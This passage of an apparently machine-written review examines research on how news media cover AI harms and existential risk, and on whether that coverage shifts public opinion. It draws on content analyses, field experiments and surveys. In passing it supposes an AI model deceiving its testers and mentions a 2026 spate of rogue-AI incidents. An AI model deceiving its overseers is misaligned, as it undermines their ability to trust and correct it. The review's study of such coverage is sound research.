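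The table shows the percentage of each country's articles that reported harms and mentioned a given type of risk, out of all its articles that reported harms. An article can mention several types. The study's other two categories, privacy and people's reliance on AI, were less common overall.

| | US | UK | India | Australia | Israel | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles reporting a harm | 7,983 | 2,114 | 1,255 | 561 | 266 | 206 |
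| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 37.4 | 36.8 | 28.9 | 34.6 | 25.2 | 44.7 |
| Malicious use | 31.1 | 38.0 | 34.6 | 38.7 | 35.0 | 32.5 |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20.2 | 21.2 | 15.5 | 20.5 | 25.9 | 24.3 |
| Safety, failures and limitations | 20.1 | 18.9 | 14.8 | 14.4 | 21.4 | 18.4 |
| Misinformation | 19.5 | 18.4 | 16.4 | 21.9 | 15.4 | 18.9 |

Some of these differences between countries may be differences between newspapers. The *Jerusalem Post* published 71 percent of the Israeli articles, and the *Daily Maverick* 72 percent of the South African ones. Allaham and colleagues suggest that South Africa's high figure for discrimination could reflect debates about the country after apartheid, but it could also reflect the interests of one newspaper's editors.

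The researchers also compared American outlets by political leaning, as rated by the website Media Bias Fact Check. In right-leaning outlets, 43.1 percent of the harm articles concerned malicious use and 36.1 percent discrimination or toxic content, compared with 36.2 and 24.9 percent in left-leaning outlets. Within these categories, right-leaning outlets wrote about chatbots biased against conservatives and a government that might use AI to push a leftist agenda. Left-leaning outlets wrote about far-right material in training data, mortgage algorithms that turned down applicants of colour, and a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match. On safety and failures, left-leaning outlets concentrated on unreliable systems and right-leaning ones on systems that might wipe out humanity. The right-leaning group is small, however, and three sites (Hot Air, NewsBusters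 and the Daily Caller) supplied about three-quarters of its articles.

### Who gets to speak

Journalists do most of the interpreting in AI news. *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) studied 1,588 articles from one quality newspaper and one tabloid in each of the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland. The articles ran from November 2020 to about two weeks before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Eleven trained coders marked every interpretation of AI and noted who offered it. Journalists supplied 62.6 percent of the interpretations, business people 13.4 percent, scientists 11.5 percent and politicians 3.2 percent. Ordinary citizens and interest groups supplied very few.

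Excluding journalists, business people account for about 36 percent of the interpretations and scientists for 31 percent, a smaller lead for business than the British findings of 2018 suggest. The coders looked for six frames. The most common, at 35.5 percent, presented AI in terms of progress, usually as something useful. The least common concerned ethics and morality.

Vicsek and colleagues recorded which kinds of people were cited in 208 articles mainly about AI, published in the same three American dailies between July 2021 and June 2022. Someone from a company appeared in 155 of them, and a researcher or engineer from outside industry in 134. Politicians or officials appeared in 35 and activists in eight.

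The coders also noted whether the people cited had a stake in the product under discussion. A university scientist developing the product, for example, counted as having a stake. In 52 articles, everyone cited had a stake, and 71 percent of these articles emphasised benefits over costs. The share was 46 percent among articles that cited people both with and without a stake, and 12 percent among articles that cited nobody with a stake.

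These figures do not show that quoting one outside critic would have made a favourable story critical, because reporters choose sources to suit the story. They interview different people about a product launch than about a wrongful arrest. Coverage also depends on the newspaper. Among articles that quoted only people with a stake, 38 percent of those in the *New York Times* still emphasised costs, compared with 7 percent of those in the *Wall Street Journal*. Vicsek and colleagues found that journalists had added their own criticism to such articles.

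The two studies seem to disagree about politicians. Vicsek and colleagues found that 63 percent of the articles in the American dailies that cited politicians or officials emphasised AI's drawbacks, while Zai and colleagues found politicians among the most enthusiastic speakers. The results probably differ because Vicsek and colleagues rated the whole article, whereas Zai and colleagues rated what the politician said, and a minister may be quoted praising AI in an article about its failures.

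When Zai and colleagues analysed their articles with software, they got a very different picture of who speaks. Politicians came first, with 32.8 percent of all voices, and journalists fell to 14.6 percent. The program counted named people and organisations that were the grammatical subject of a sentence, whether or not they expressed a view. It would count a president who signs a bill but usually miss the reporter who explains it, because reporters seldom name themselves in their own articles. Large automated counts of "voices" in AI news may therefore include people who appear in the news without expressing a view.

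### Why studies disagree about tone

Most studies, like the review of 30 earlier studies mentioned in the previous section, find more favourable than unfavourable coverage, but they differ widely on the size of the gap. One recent example is *Covering AI in Danish business* (Vestergaard, Lind and Scharnberg, 2026), which analysed articles from 2025 about AI in Danish companies. The three are journalists, and an industry foundation supported their fellowship programme. Another example, *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative*, analysed more than 20,000 headlines.

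| Study | Material | Period | Text rated | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicsek and colleagues | 208 articles, three US dailies | July 2021 to June 2022 | Whole article | 46% | 37% |
| *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* | 20,581 headlines | August 2024 to July 2025 | Headline | 18.3% | 5.1% |
| Vestergaard and colleagues | 498 articles, Danish media | 2025 | Headline and subheading | 47% | 21% |

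Much of the variation comes from the choice of outlets. In the American study, 58 percent of the *Wall Street Journal*'s articles emphasised benefits, compared with 38 percent in the *New York Times* and 29 percent in the *Washington Post*. The *Journal* supplied almost half of the sample. If each newspaper counted equally, only about 42 percent of articles would emphasise benefits, compared with 40 percent for costs. In Denmark, 54 percent of articles in trade media were favourable and 11 percent unfavourable, whereas national news media were almost evenly split, at 38 and 34 percent.

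The results also depend on which subject researchers choose. The Danish team searched for stories about companies, and a third of the stories, the largest group, dealt with a firm's strategy or market position. Only 27 of the 498 articles were mainly about companies that made little or no use of AI. A sample of stories about schools or the police might look quite different.

Even careful readers disagree about tone. Before starting their study, Vestergaard and colleagues each rated the same ten articles on a five-point scale from strongly positive to strongly negative. All three gave the same rating only a quarter of the time. Agreement improved when they cut the scale to three points. Headlines also give coders little information, which may be why more than three-quarters of those in the largest sample counted as neither positive nor negative.

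Automated analysis can even produce the opposite result from human coding. For stories about progress and about the economy, Zai and colleagues' human coders found mostly favourable positions, while the automated analysis of the same articles found mostly unfavourable ones. The program grouped words that tend to occur together and estimated how positive or negative they were. It could not identify what an article argued, so it could rate a favourable article about an AI system that detects cancer as negative because of the many negative words in it.

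The results also depend on whether a study looks at what articles say about AI now or about its future. *Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)* (Paluch, 2026) used word-counting software to analyse 14,752 articles from 14 American outlets. The articles' emotional tone became slightly more negative over the seven years, but their language about the future became more hopeful, especially in centrist outlets. Vicsek and colleagues found a similar split. Most articles that compared AI's present with its future expected at least some improvement, while articles that dealt only with the present emphasised drawbacks more often than benefits.

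Events seem to affect the tone of coverage less than one might expect. Paluch compared the months before and after the releases of three OpenAI systems, GPT-1, GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and found a reliable overall change in tone only for GPT-3, after which coverage became more negative. However, the search required the exact phrase "artificial intelligence", so it missed articles that mentioned only ChatGPT.

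### How often extinction comes up

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) appears to be the only study that has counted stories about existential risk across many countries. It applied much the same procedure to English-language outlets in 27 countries over the same 34 months. GPT-4o found at least one harm in 16,312 of 42,853 AI articles. Of those, 7.24 percent, or about 2.8 percent of the full sample, mentioned an existential risk, a category that included human extinction, loss of control over AI systems and systems that act against human interests.

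By comparison, 50.6 percent of the harm articles mentioned societal harms such as job losses and political deception, 32.9 percent mentioned legal harms such as discrimination and invasions of privacy, and 1.86 percent mentioned environmental damage. Outlets from Europe and the Middle East mentioned existential risk most often, at about 9 percent, and African outlets mentioned it least often. Right-leaning outlets mentioned it more often than left-leaning ones (9.1 percent versus 6.8 percent).

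These figures are rough, because the model's average F1 score across categories was only 0.60. The researchers therefore reported only categories in which the model found at least 70 percent of the examples that human coders had identified. In some of these, over a third of the items the model selected did not match the human coding, although many of the mismatches were defensible. Like the six-country study, this study also had a problem with paywalls, and it lost almost three-quarters of its articles at retrieval.

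Before ChatGPT, the subject was rarer still in the American dailies. Vicsek and colleagues found only a few mentions of a threat to humanity in their 208 articles, although 9 percent mentioned unforeseen or runaway risks. The term "superintelligence" was almost absent, and articles that used it usually criticised the idea as unrealistic. By 2024, extinction had become a recognisable theme. *Artificial Intelligence in 2024* (2025), a thesis on 300 articles from the same three newspapers, lists existential risk among the main fears in the coverage, alongside disinformation, lost jobs, biased algorithms and environmental costs.

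Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear how much attention extinction or loss of control has received since the newest models appeared. There is no good measure of how well the press covers AI incidents either. The AI Incident Database takes many of its reports from newspapers, so an incident that no reporter noticed may be missing from it. A fair test would take a list of incidents from another source, such as companies' own disclosures, and check how many reached the news.

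### Hype, panic and neglect

Many critics say that reporters repeat the industry's hype. In 2022 the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan published a list of 18 common pitfalls in AI journalism, including giving an uncritical platform to people with a financial interest. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna also criticise the term "AI" itself, which their book *The AI Con* (2025) treats as largely a marketing label. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who formerly led Google's ethical AI team, urged the media in a 2022 *Washington Post* article to stop "falling for the bedazzlement of seemingly magical AI systems". In a post quoted by the Reuters Institute, Gebru also accused news organisations of hyping AI in each boom without looking up what they wrote in earlier ones.

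Vicsek and colleagues tested part of this complaint by looking for grand language, such as comparisons between AI and the discovery of fire. Most of the 208 articles contained no such language. Descriptions of AI as falling short of earlier promises were more common than hype. When hype appeared, it often took up a sentence or two and came from someone developing the product. The *Wall Street Journal*, the most favourable of the three newspapers, published whole articles criticising AI hype.

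That evidence stops five months before ChatGPT's release, and later findings are mixed. *A Model for Analyzing Media Discourse* (2026) found that British news presented generative AI as "Revolutionary" and "Human-Like". But the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of one American, one Dutch and one Brazilian newspaper up to September 2023. That study found some fascination with ChatGPT, but more critical reporting than the complaint would suggest.

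The critics have better evidence when they object to whose views of AI get space. Business people were the largest group of outside sources in the four-country study, and articles that cited only people with a stake in a product were mostly favourable. It is harder to establish whether the praise was exaggerated, because a researcher would have to compare each claim with what the system could do then or did later. Some sober articles would also do badly by that standard. More than half of the articles in the American dailies mentioned AI's shortcomings, and some told readers to expect small, gradual steps just before several years of very rapid progress.

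Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who researches media coverage of technology, thinks the press has spread panic. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, she recalls a June 2023 *Time* cover about the end of humanity and cites an analysis of British headlines from early 2023 in which only 13 percent were about positive uses of AI. She also complains that reporters rarely say who is behind the warnings. Many come from people in two overlapping movements: rationality, which aims to improve reasoning, and effective altruism, which tries to work out how charity can do the most good. A few very rich donors have paid for much of this work.

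The headline figure is weaker evidence than it seems, since a headline that isn't positive need not be alarming. According to Nieman Lab, early research found that British headlines swung between promises to solve society's problems and warnings of imminent danger. Existential risk was also a small part of the coverage in the 27-country study. But that study averages coverage over almost three years, which could hide a burst of alarm in the spring of 2023, and it counts a magazine cover the same as a paragraph on an inside page.

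It also doesn't account for how many people read each story. Weiss-Blatt cites a *Guardian* writer who said an article on AI's worst cases had drawn five times as many readers as one on its best cases. If every article on existential risk had five times the readers of other AI articles, 2.8 percent of the articles would account for about 13 percent of the reading. That assumption rests on a single pair of articles, but the calculation shows how readers could see far more alarming coverage than a count of articles implies. Weiss-Blatt also thinks the mood has since moved from threat towards opportunity, which fits the headlines from 2024 and 2025.

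Some critics of hype also blame the industry for the talk of extinction. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that AI companies respond to the threat of regulation by flooding the debate with possible future risks. Paganoni and Becerra (2026), in *Reframing Datafication*, give this view some support. They examined 836 English and 826 Spanish articles, mostly from 2019 to 2024, and found that major technology leaders often described AI as a threat to humanity. Weiss-Blatt, by contrast, traces the warnings to people who want to stop or slow the companies.

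The two explanations overlap more than they seem to. Freethink quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the rationalist forum LessWrong, as claiming that the forum's ideas heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. Counting quotations cannot show whether an executive who warns of extinction is sincere, self-interested or both.

People who work on AI safety have the opposite complaint, that the press neglects the gravest risks or dismisses them as marketing. They can point out that only 7 percent of the articles about AI's harms in the 27-country study mentioned existential risk, though that was almost four times as many as mentioned environmental damage. Whether 7 percent is too little depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how soon it might come, which a count of articles can't settle. The six-country study's figures for safety and failures are higher, between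 14 and 21 percent, but that category also includes chatbots whose safeguards break easily and systems whose decisions nobody can explain.

Coverage can be alarming and still neglect the evidence about a risk. Existing counts don't distinguish between an article that opens with a warning that AI could kill everyone but never examines the evidence and a long investigation into a company's safety tests. To test the safety advocates' complaint, coders would need to record whether an article examined evidence about a risk, such as test results or an actual incident, or only quoted someone who was worried about it.

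## What field experiments and panel surveys show about real readers

Two of the most informative field experiments on news readers were not about AI, but they suggest how large the effects of AI news might be. Panel surveys have followed people's views of AI.

### Publishing on randomly chosen dates

King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas*, avoided reverse causation by tossing a coin to decide when stories would appear. They recruited 48 mostly small American outlets, some of which helped only with trial runs. Those in the experiment itself included *The Nation*, *Ms. Magazine* and *Truthout*.

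In each experiment, two to five outlets chose a subject within a broad policy area, such as immigration, and each wrote roughly one article on it. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks when they expected no major news in that area. They would have avoided, for example, a week with a scheduled presidential speech on immigration. A coin toss determined in which week the outlets published their articles, and they carried on as usual in the other. The researchers then compared the number of Twitter posts about the whole policy area in the two weeks. They ran the experiment 35 times between October 2014 and March 2016, across 11 policy areas.

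The study randomised weeks because it could not easily randomise people. Anyone in the country can read a published article or hear about it from someone who has, so there is no unexposed group to compare with the readers. Each experiment therefore yields only one comparison, even though it might reach millions of people.

In publication weeks, the outlets ran about three more articles on the policy area than in the other weeks. King and colleagues estimated that this led to 13,166 more posts about the area over six days. That is 62.7 percent of a normal day's volume, or an increase of about 10 percent over the whole period. The effect was strongest on the first day and had vanished by the sixth. It was about the same size among Democrats and Republicans, and among men and women.

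The estimate is very uncertain. Each experiment was expensive, so the researchers added experiments only until the results were statistically significant. They roughly calculated a plausible range from about zero to twice the estimate, with values near the middle more likely. Stopping this way can also make an effect look somewhat larger than it is, because a run of strong results ends the data collection.

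The page views are another reason for caution about the estimate of 13,166 extra posts. The articles attracted an estimated 26,720 extra views, only about two for each extra post, and readers rarely post about half of what they read. Only about 570 extra posts concerned the specific subjects of the articles. The page-view figure is probably too low, and some people may have joined the discussion after seeing other posts rather than reading an article. But the true increase in posts could also be well below the estimate.

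The articles also shifted the balance of opinion in the posts towards their own side by about 2.3 percentage points, though the researchers could distinguish this shift from chance only by pooling five or six days of data. The shift does not show that anyone changed their mind, because the balance would also move if articles sympathetic to immigrants prompted sympathisers to post when they would otherwise have kept quiet.

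### True and false stories on a German news site

Anand, King and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets*, tested what individual readers take from a news story. Between December 2022 and October 2023, they ran four experiments with Focus Online, a news site that reaches about 45 percent of Germany's adult internet users each month. The experiments covered crime, unemployment, renewable energy and the gender pay gap.

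Visitors who agreed to take part saw a copy of the normal homepage that the researchers controlled. It had a news story at the top left and a sponsored item, an advertisement laid out like news, at the top right. One of the two was about the topic of the experiment, and the other was a bread recipe. The researchers randomly assigned the position of the item on the topic and whether it was true or false. The true version of the crime story reported that crime had fallen for the fifth year in a row, and the false version reported that it had risen for the fifth year in a row. The sponsored versions named TruthExpress.de, a site the researchers had invented, as their source. As soon as a visitor clicked or scrolled, the page closed and the visitor answered three questions, about a fact, an attitude and a policy.

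When the crime item appeared as news, 68.5 percent of people who saw the true version answered correctly that crime had fallen, compared with 35.2 percent of those who saw the false version. (The regression table in the paper's appendix implies lower levels, 53 and 18 percent, but almost the same gap.) The table below shows the gap in correct answers for each topic, in percentage points.

| Topic | Participants | Gap when the item was news | Gap when the item was sponsored |
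|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 3,251 | 33 | 24 |
| Unemployment | 4,296 | 24 | 16 |
| Renewable energy | 3,738 | 30 | 17 |
| Gender pay gap | 3,947 | 23 | 11 |

An unknown advertiser had between half and three-quarters as much effect as the site's own news pages. The researchers had also offered to buy space for an invented story on a major news site. The site accepted at once, but the researchers never completed the purchase.

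These gaps overstate how much people learn from an accurate story. Every participant saw either a true or a false item on the topic, so the gap combines what one group learned from the true version with the mistakes the other group picked up from the false one. A comparison with people who saw neither would probably show a smaller effect.

Attitudes and policy preferences hardly changed. People who saw the true and false versions of the news stories gave answers within about 3 points of each other, and none of the differences was statistically significant. One result for the sponsored items, on tax credits for renewable energy, was about two standard errors from zero. But the four experiments produced 16 such comparisons, and about one in 20 would look that large by chance if there were no effect.

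Anand and colleagues describe the effects on attitudes and policy preferences as approximately zero. Their results rule out large effects, but each comparison has a margin of error of roughly 3 to 5 points, so a small effect could have gone undetected. Some of the questions were also a weak test. For example, after seeing the crime story, visitors reported how safe they felt walking alone in their neighbourhood after dark, but a national statistic gives people little reason to feel safer there.

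The experiments also measured only the effect of a single item, moments after visitors saw it, with no later follow-up. But the invitation had warned visitors that they might see incorrect information, which makes the effect on their knowledge more striking.

### How both results can hold

The American experiments found that a few articles could change a national discussion, while the German ones found that a story on a major site did not change its readers' opinions. These results are compatible because a story can prompt discussion by teaching people a fact, or reminding them of a subject they already care about, without changing which side they are on.

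To find an effect, the two studies also needed very different numbers of people to react. Even if a different person wrote each of the 13,166 extra posts, the writers would be only about one in 20,000 American adults. A sample of 4,000 readers would probably include none of them. The 2.3-point shift in the balance of posts would also be too small for any of the German experiments to detect reliably, so the two studies would not conflict even if some of that shift came from people changing their minds.

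By analogy, a report that an AI model had deceived its testers would probably inform many readers of the deception, and might start a few days of discussion, but would do little by itself to change support for regulation. This prediction is uncertain for two reasons. Most people settled their views on crime and immigration long ago, and their views on advanced AI may be easier to change. Agenda-setting and cultivation are also supposed to work through months or years of repeated coverage, which neither team studied.

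### Learning about ChatGPT from Dutch newspapers

In *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025) followed Dutch readers through most of 2023 to see whether the newly released ChatGPT would set off a moral panic. Researchers have often blamed the press for such periods of intense, disproportionate alarm.

A polling company recruited 2,216 adults for a five-wave survey. The second wave, in January and February 2023, through the fifth, in September and October, included questions about ChatGPT. After the researchers removed careless respondents and people who first said they had heard of ChatGPT and later said they never had, 1,212 people remained in the second wave and 750 in the fifth. The researchers also collected 2,056 articles about ChatGPT from eight national newspapers and three news sites, which they counted as 17 outlets because they treated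 print and online editions separately.

To estimate how much ChatGPT news each person had come across, they multiplied the number of days a week the person used each outlet (u) by the number of articles about ChatGPT it had published in the four weeks before the interview (a). They added up the results and took the natural logarithm, so that a few very heavy readers would not dominate:

exposure = ln(u1a1 + u2a2 + … + u17a17)

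For example, suppose a newspaper has published 20 articles and a news site has published 10. Someone who reads the newspaper six days a week and visits the site three days a week has a total of 6 × 20 + 3 × 10 = 150 and an exposure score of about 5. The average score in the study was just under 4. To measure exposure to good or bad news about ChatGPT, the researchers also multiplied each outlet's contribution by the tone of its articles, which a language model rated sentence by sentence.

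Awareness of ChatGPT spread quickly, from 56 percent in the first survey that included the question to 88 percent by the autumn. People with more exposure heard of it sooner. Among those who had not heard of it by one wave, the model predicts that 54 percent with high exposure (one standard deviation above the average) would hear of it by the next, compared with 45 percent with low exposure (one standard deviation below).

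Frequent newspaper readers are probably more curious than other people and might have heard of ChatGPT anyway. The researchers partly addressed this by controlling for education, television and social media use, enthusiasm for technology and skill at finding information online. The survey itself raised awareness, because respondents who had not heard of ChatGPT in February learned the name from the question. This inflates the overall rise but should not affect frequent readers more than others.

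Exposure to coverage did not predict what people thought of ChatGPT. On scales from 1 to 7, respondents who had heard of it gave an average of about 5 for how much it would affect society and about 3.5, slightly on the pessimistic side, for whether it would make society worse or better. Changes in their answers did not differ reliably with how positively or negatively their newspapers wrote about ChatGPT.

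The estimates are fairly precise. Dubèl and colleagues found that people whose exposure to positive news was one standard deviation higher were 0.04 standard deviations more optimistic, with an upper limit of about 0.1 after allowing for the margin of error. However, the exposure score is only a rough estimate of what respondents read. It is based on reading habits they reported once, at the start, and someone who opens a news site every day may skip every article about technology. Random errors of this kind usually make a real effect look smaller than it is.

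Neither the press nor the public panicked. Coverage rose at first and then declined, its tone showed no overall trend, and the share of negative sentences fell slightly. In the researchers' model, people expected slightly less impact from ChatGPT over time, although the average rating was higher in the autumn (5.11) than in the first survey to include the question (4.83). This is probably because the model compares each answer with the same person's previous one, so it leaves out the first survey, and the average barely changed after the second (5.17). The study is good evidence that ordinary coverage made people aware that ChatGPT existed. It is much weaker evidence of how readers would react to months of alarming stories, because Dutch newspapers did not print them.

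### Technology news, entertainment and support for AI

American research from before ChatGPT gives more reason to think that news can affect attitudes. Brewer and colleagues interviewed a representative sample of 1,936 adults in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again that autumn. In the first interview, they asked what came to mind first when people thought about artificial intelligence. Almost half gave general answers such as "robots" or "computers". Thirteen percent mentioned something going badly wrong (the Pandora's box frame) and 9 percent mentioned progress, whereas news coverage at the time emphasized progress more. Only about 3 percent (56 people) thought first of AI taking over or ending the world, and 11 percent mentioned science fiction.

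People who followed technology news more often were more likely to mention progress, but also more likely to mention things going wrong. They may have learned both frames from the coverage, or people who already had opinions about AI may have been more likely to read about it.

The second interview gave a better test. The researchers measured support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4, using questions about its development, public funding and a possible ban. Among people with the same initial support, those who followed technology news nearly every day ended up about 0.3 points more supportive than those who followed it less than a few times a month. Watching science fiction and talking about technology had no reliable effect on average. But the link with news was stronger among people who did either often, and close to zero among those who did neither. These combinations explained less than 1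 percent of the variation in later attitudes.

The Dutch and American results may differ because of how the researchers measured news. Brewer and colleagues asked how often people sought out news about technology, which mostly attracts people who like technology. They controlled for people's reliance on technology and their deference to scientists but, unlike Dubèl and colleagues, not for general enthusiasm about technology. An enthusiast might both read technology news and grow fonder of AI over six months without the news causing the change. News may also have had more influence in 2020, when few people had used a chatbot and most had little else to base their views on.

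News and entertainment may affect different parts of people's outlook. Lim and colleagues distinguish first-order cultivation, which affects estimates of facts, from second-order cultivation, which affects attitudes and feelings. For example, someone who watches many films about intelligent machines could come to expect human-level AI sooner (first-order) or to dread it (second-order). Their study links exposure to portrayals of AI with people's estimates of AI development, and describes separate cognitive and emotional pathways for news and entertainment. But people choose what they watch and read, so viewers who fear AI may have feared it before they saw the films.

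*In AI We Trust* (2025) used a nationally representative survey of American adults and found that the link between people's media diets and their trust in those who manage AI differed between liberals and conservatives. The two groups may interpret the same stories differently, or they may read different outlets, as the contrast between left-leaning and right-leaning coverage of AI's harms would suggest. A survey cannot distinguish between these explanations unless it records which stories each person saw.

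### The rise in unprompted concern about extinction

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to raise awareness of existential risks, has repeatedly asked Americans to list the three events they think are most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. The question does not mention AI. The Observatory counts respondents as aware of the risk if they list AI, robots or computers, but not if they give only a vague answer such as "technology".

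The share of the US public naming AI as an existential risk rose from 7 percent in December 2022 to 24 percent three years later, according to the Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*. Its follow-up, *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, reported a further rise in 2026.

With about 300 respondents, each figure has a sizable sampling error. The usual 95 percent margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share and n is the number of respondents. For the latest survey, this is 1.96 × √(0.34 × 0.66/300), or a little over 5 percentage points. The change between two surveys has a larger margin than either figure because both have sampling error. The table gives the margins in percentage points, assuming 300 respondents each time.

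| Survey | Named AI | Margin | Change since previous survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | ±3 | |
| April 2023 | 12% | ±4 | +5 (±5) |
| April 2024 | 15% | ±4 | +3 (±5) |
| December 2025 | 24% | ±5 | +9 (±6) |
| 2026 | 34% | ±5 | +10 (±7) |

Chance cannot plausibly explain the total rise of 27 points, which has a margin of error of about 6 points. The individual steps are less certain, and the rise between April 2023 and April 2024 could easily be noise.

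The Observatory also suggests, more tentatively, that awareness is now rising faster. If the last two surveys were about eight months apart, the rate rose from roughly 0.45 points a month to 1.25. But that increase of 0.8 points has a margin of error of about 1.1, so it could be due to chance.

These margins also assume a random sample of Americans, which the Observatory did not have. It recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people sign up for paid studies. Such people spend a lot of time online and may hear more about AI than other Americans. Part of the trend could also come from changes in Prolific's users between 2022 and 2026, or from participants submitting a chatbot's answer as their own, a practice that would have been rare in December 2022. The Observatory calls the method rough, notes that some participants do not take the questions seriously, and does not consider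 the 34 percent figure very meaningful on its own.

Other large surveys have better samples. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, polled 2,444 American adults on April 14, 2023, the same month as the Observatory's second survey, and adjusted the answers to match the population. Before that adjustment, a sample of this size has a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. The poll also asked which existential threats people thought most likely.

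Question wording can matter far more than sample size. When Monmouth University asked Americans in 2023, 55 percent were at least somewhat worried that intelligent machines could one day threaten the human race's existence, up from 44 percent in 2015. Yet in April 2023, only 12 percent of the Observatory's participants brought up AI themselves when asked about causes of human extinction. Many people will agree that AI is a danger when a pollster suggests it, but do not think of it unprompted. The Observatory's question comes closer to measuring salience, although only among causes of extinction.

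Readers of the Observatory's earlier post also objected that someone who knows the arguments about AI but thinks three other disasters more likely would count as unaware. They added that a place in the top three reveals little about how likely a person thinks extinction is. The Observatory replied that few people can name three other serious extinction risks, and that asking for probabilities had usually produced similar trends. The ranking also complicates comparisons over time. The first survey took place during the Covid-19 pandemic, and if fewer people now list a pandemic, more could list AI in their top three even if nobody has become more worried about it.

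The Observatory also reports that people who name AI as a danger often support strong measures, such as a government-mandated pause in AI development, as do some people who don't name it. This is another correlation, and people who already distrust technology companies may be more likely both to see AI as a danger and to support restrictions.

The Observatory suggests that the rise was caused by faster progress in AI, what it calls the "rogue AI summer" of 2026, and media attention to that summer's incidents. That is plausible, but a series of five surveys cannot separate the possible causes, because almost anything that grew between 2022 and 2026 will correlate with the Observatory's figures. Over those years AI systems became more capable, more people used them at work and at home, incidents became more prominent, and newspapers published more about all of it.

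These causes also affect each other. Most people learn of an incident only through news coverage, so the incident does not affect them separately from the coverage. Someone who uses a chatbot every day is more likely to open a story about one that misbehaved. Counting the articles published before each survey would not separate the causes, because incidents or wider use could still increase both the number of articles and people's concern.

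Researchers can ask the narrower question of how much an extra story adds to what people already know and experience. The Observatory has tested single news items, but King and colleagues' method would work in a natural setting. Several outlets could finish an investigation into AI safety testing and toss a coin to decide which of two quiet weeks to publish it in, while researchers survey a new sample of the public each week. With 300 people a week, the researchers could reliably detect only changes of about 7 percentage points or more in the share naming AI. To detect a 2-point change, they would need to survey about 4,300 people a week.

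## Experiments that show people news items and arguments about AI risk

Newsrooms rarely agree to publish on randomly chosen dates. It is much easier to show people a story online and ask what they think of it, and both academics and campaign groups have tested news items and arguments about AI risk this way. Most of the tests find that people become more worried, but several have no control group, and no study seems to have checked whether the worry was still there a week later.

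### Before-and-after tests of real news items

In December 2022 the Existential Risk Observatory, which also ran the awareness surveys described earlier, began testing real news items on small groups. Its researcher Alexia Georgiadis surveyed ten groups of 50 people in the United States and the Netherlands, asking each participant the same questions before and after they read an article or watched a video (Otto 2023, *Paper Summary*). The items included a CNN video about Stephen Hawking's warnings, a video by the YouTuber PewDiePie, and articles from Vox and the *Washington Post*. In April 2023 the Observatory repeated the test with seven newer items and 350 Americans.

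As in the awareness surveys, participants listed three likely causes of human extinction. The Observatory counted them as more aware if they added AI to their list afterwards or ranked it higher. Participants also estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, and in April 2023 they rated their concern about this from 0 to 10.

In the first round, the share of each group that became more aware by this definition ranged from 26 to 64 percent and averaged 40 percent. The average estimate of the chance of extinction from AI rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent. The table shows six of the seven items from the second round.

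| Item | More aware | Rise in estimated chance of extinction | Rise in concern (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Economist* | 52% | about 8 points | 1.5 |
| CNN, Stuart Russell | 48% | 9 points | 1.5 |
| CNBC, Gary Marcus | 48% | 9 points | 1.3 |
| *Time*, Eliezer Yudkowsky | 48% | 11 points | 1.3 |
| Fox News article | about 30% | about 4 points | 0.9 |
| Fox News video | about 30% | about 8 points | 0.7 |

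The seventh item was a *Time* article that Otto Barten of the Observatory wrote with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It raised the average estimate by only about 4 points.

The main weakness of these tests is that nobody answered the questions twice without seeing an item about AI. Before participants listed extinction events a second time, they had already estimated the chance that AI would wipe out humanity, so some would probably have added AI to their list even after watching an unrelated video. A control group that read something unrelated, like the bread recipe on the German news site's homepage, would have shown how many. The awareness figures also count only upward moves, so random changes in people's answers can raise the figures but not lower them.

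Fifty people per item is too few to rank the items reliably. *The Economist*'s 52 percent has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, and its lead over CNN is only two people. The 22-point gap between *The Economist* and Fox News is slightly larger than its margin of error of about 19 points, but choosing the best and worst results to compare makes a large gap more likely by chance. The combined figure is 30 percent for the two Fox items and 49 percent for the four others in the table, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain.

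The Observatory suggests that trust explains the gap. More than 80 percent of participants expressed some trust in *The Economist*, CNN, CNBC and *Time*, compared with 55 and 62 percent in the two Fox groups. But the material also differed between outlets. The Fox video was about the White House's response to concerns about AI, while the CNN item was an expert's case for stopping experiments. To isolate the effect of trust, researchers would have to show the same text under different outlets' names. In a separate experiment on AI's environmental impact, whether the message came from a scientist or a journalist made little difference.

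The participants may also have been unusually hard for Fox to persuade. Peter Wildeford, commenting on the first round, warned that samples from Prolific are quite liberal and well educated unless researchers reweight them, and that 74 percent of Prolific's users had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump.

It is easy to be wrong about why a single item succeeded. The CNN video about Hawking did especially well in the first round, and one reader credited Hawking's reputation. Another pointed out that a CNBC article mostly about Hawking had not done especially well, and that most of the CNN video was an interview with the filmmaker James Barrat.

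The Observatory also misreported how much unprompted mentions of AI grew between the two rounds. They rose from 6.9 to 12.3 percent, which is growth of 78 percent. The Observatory reported growth of 178 percent, but the later figure is 178 percent of the earlier one.

Neither round included a follow-up. Otto cites earlier research in which about half of measured effects persisted, but applying that result to these items is an assumption.

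### Support for a pause

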